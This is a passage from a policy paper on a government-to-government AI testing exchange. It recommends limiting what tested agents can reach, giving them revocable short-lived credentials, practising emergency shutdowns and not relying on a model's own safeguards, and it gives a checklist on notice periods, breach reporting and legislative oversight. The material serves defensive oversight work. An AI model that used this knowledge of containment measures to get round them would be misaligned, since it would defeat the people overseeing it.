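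The two governments should therefore agree on minimum standards for any test that uses shared material. Australian guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, would be a good starting point. It recommends limiting what agents can reach, giving them short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and practising emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Before sending a test network, a supplier could ask for a record of the recipient's last shutdown exercise. Early signs of trouble would include tests that nobody watches live and security decisions last reviewed when a much weaker model came out.

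### A checklist for an AI exchange

Officials could use the following list before signing an agreement and repeat the checks every year.

| Point | What to agree | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice periods | Six months to end the exchange, and 14 days to suspend routine sharing unless there has been a breach | Ask each working group what it would need to replace and how long that would take |
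| Urgent warnings during disputes | Duty officers keep their authority to send warnings unless a minister or head of agency orders them to stop in writing | Hold a practice in which every other channel is closed |
| Independent testing capacity | Each institute keeps specialists in hacking, biological risks and safeguards | Test one downloadable model a year without the partner's methods and compare the results |
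| Breach reporting | A first report to the supplier within 24 hours, even if the facts are uncertain, and a list of affected items within three days | Pick a shared item at random and see how long it takes to name everyone who has opened it |
| Oversight by cleared legislators | One named committee in each country can see the records of findings, refusals, suspensions and breaches | Have each committee publish how long officials took to answer its requests |
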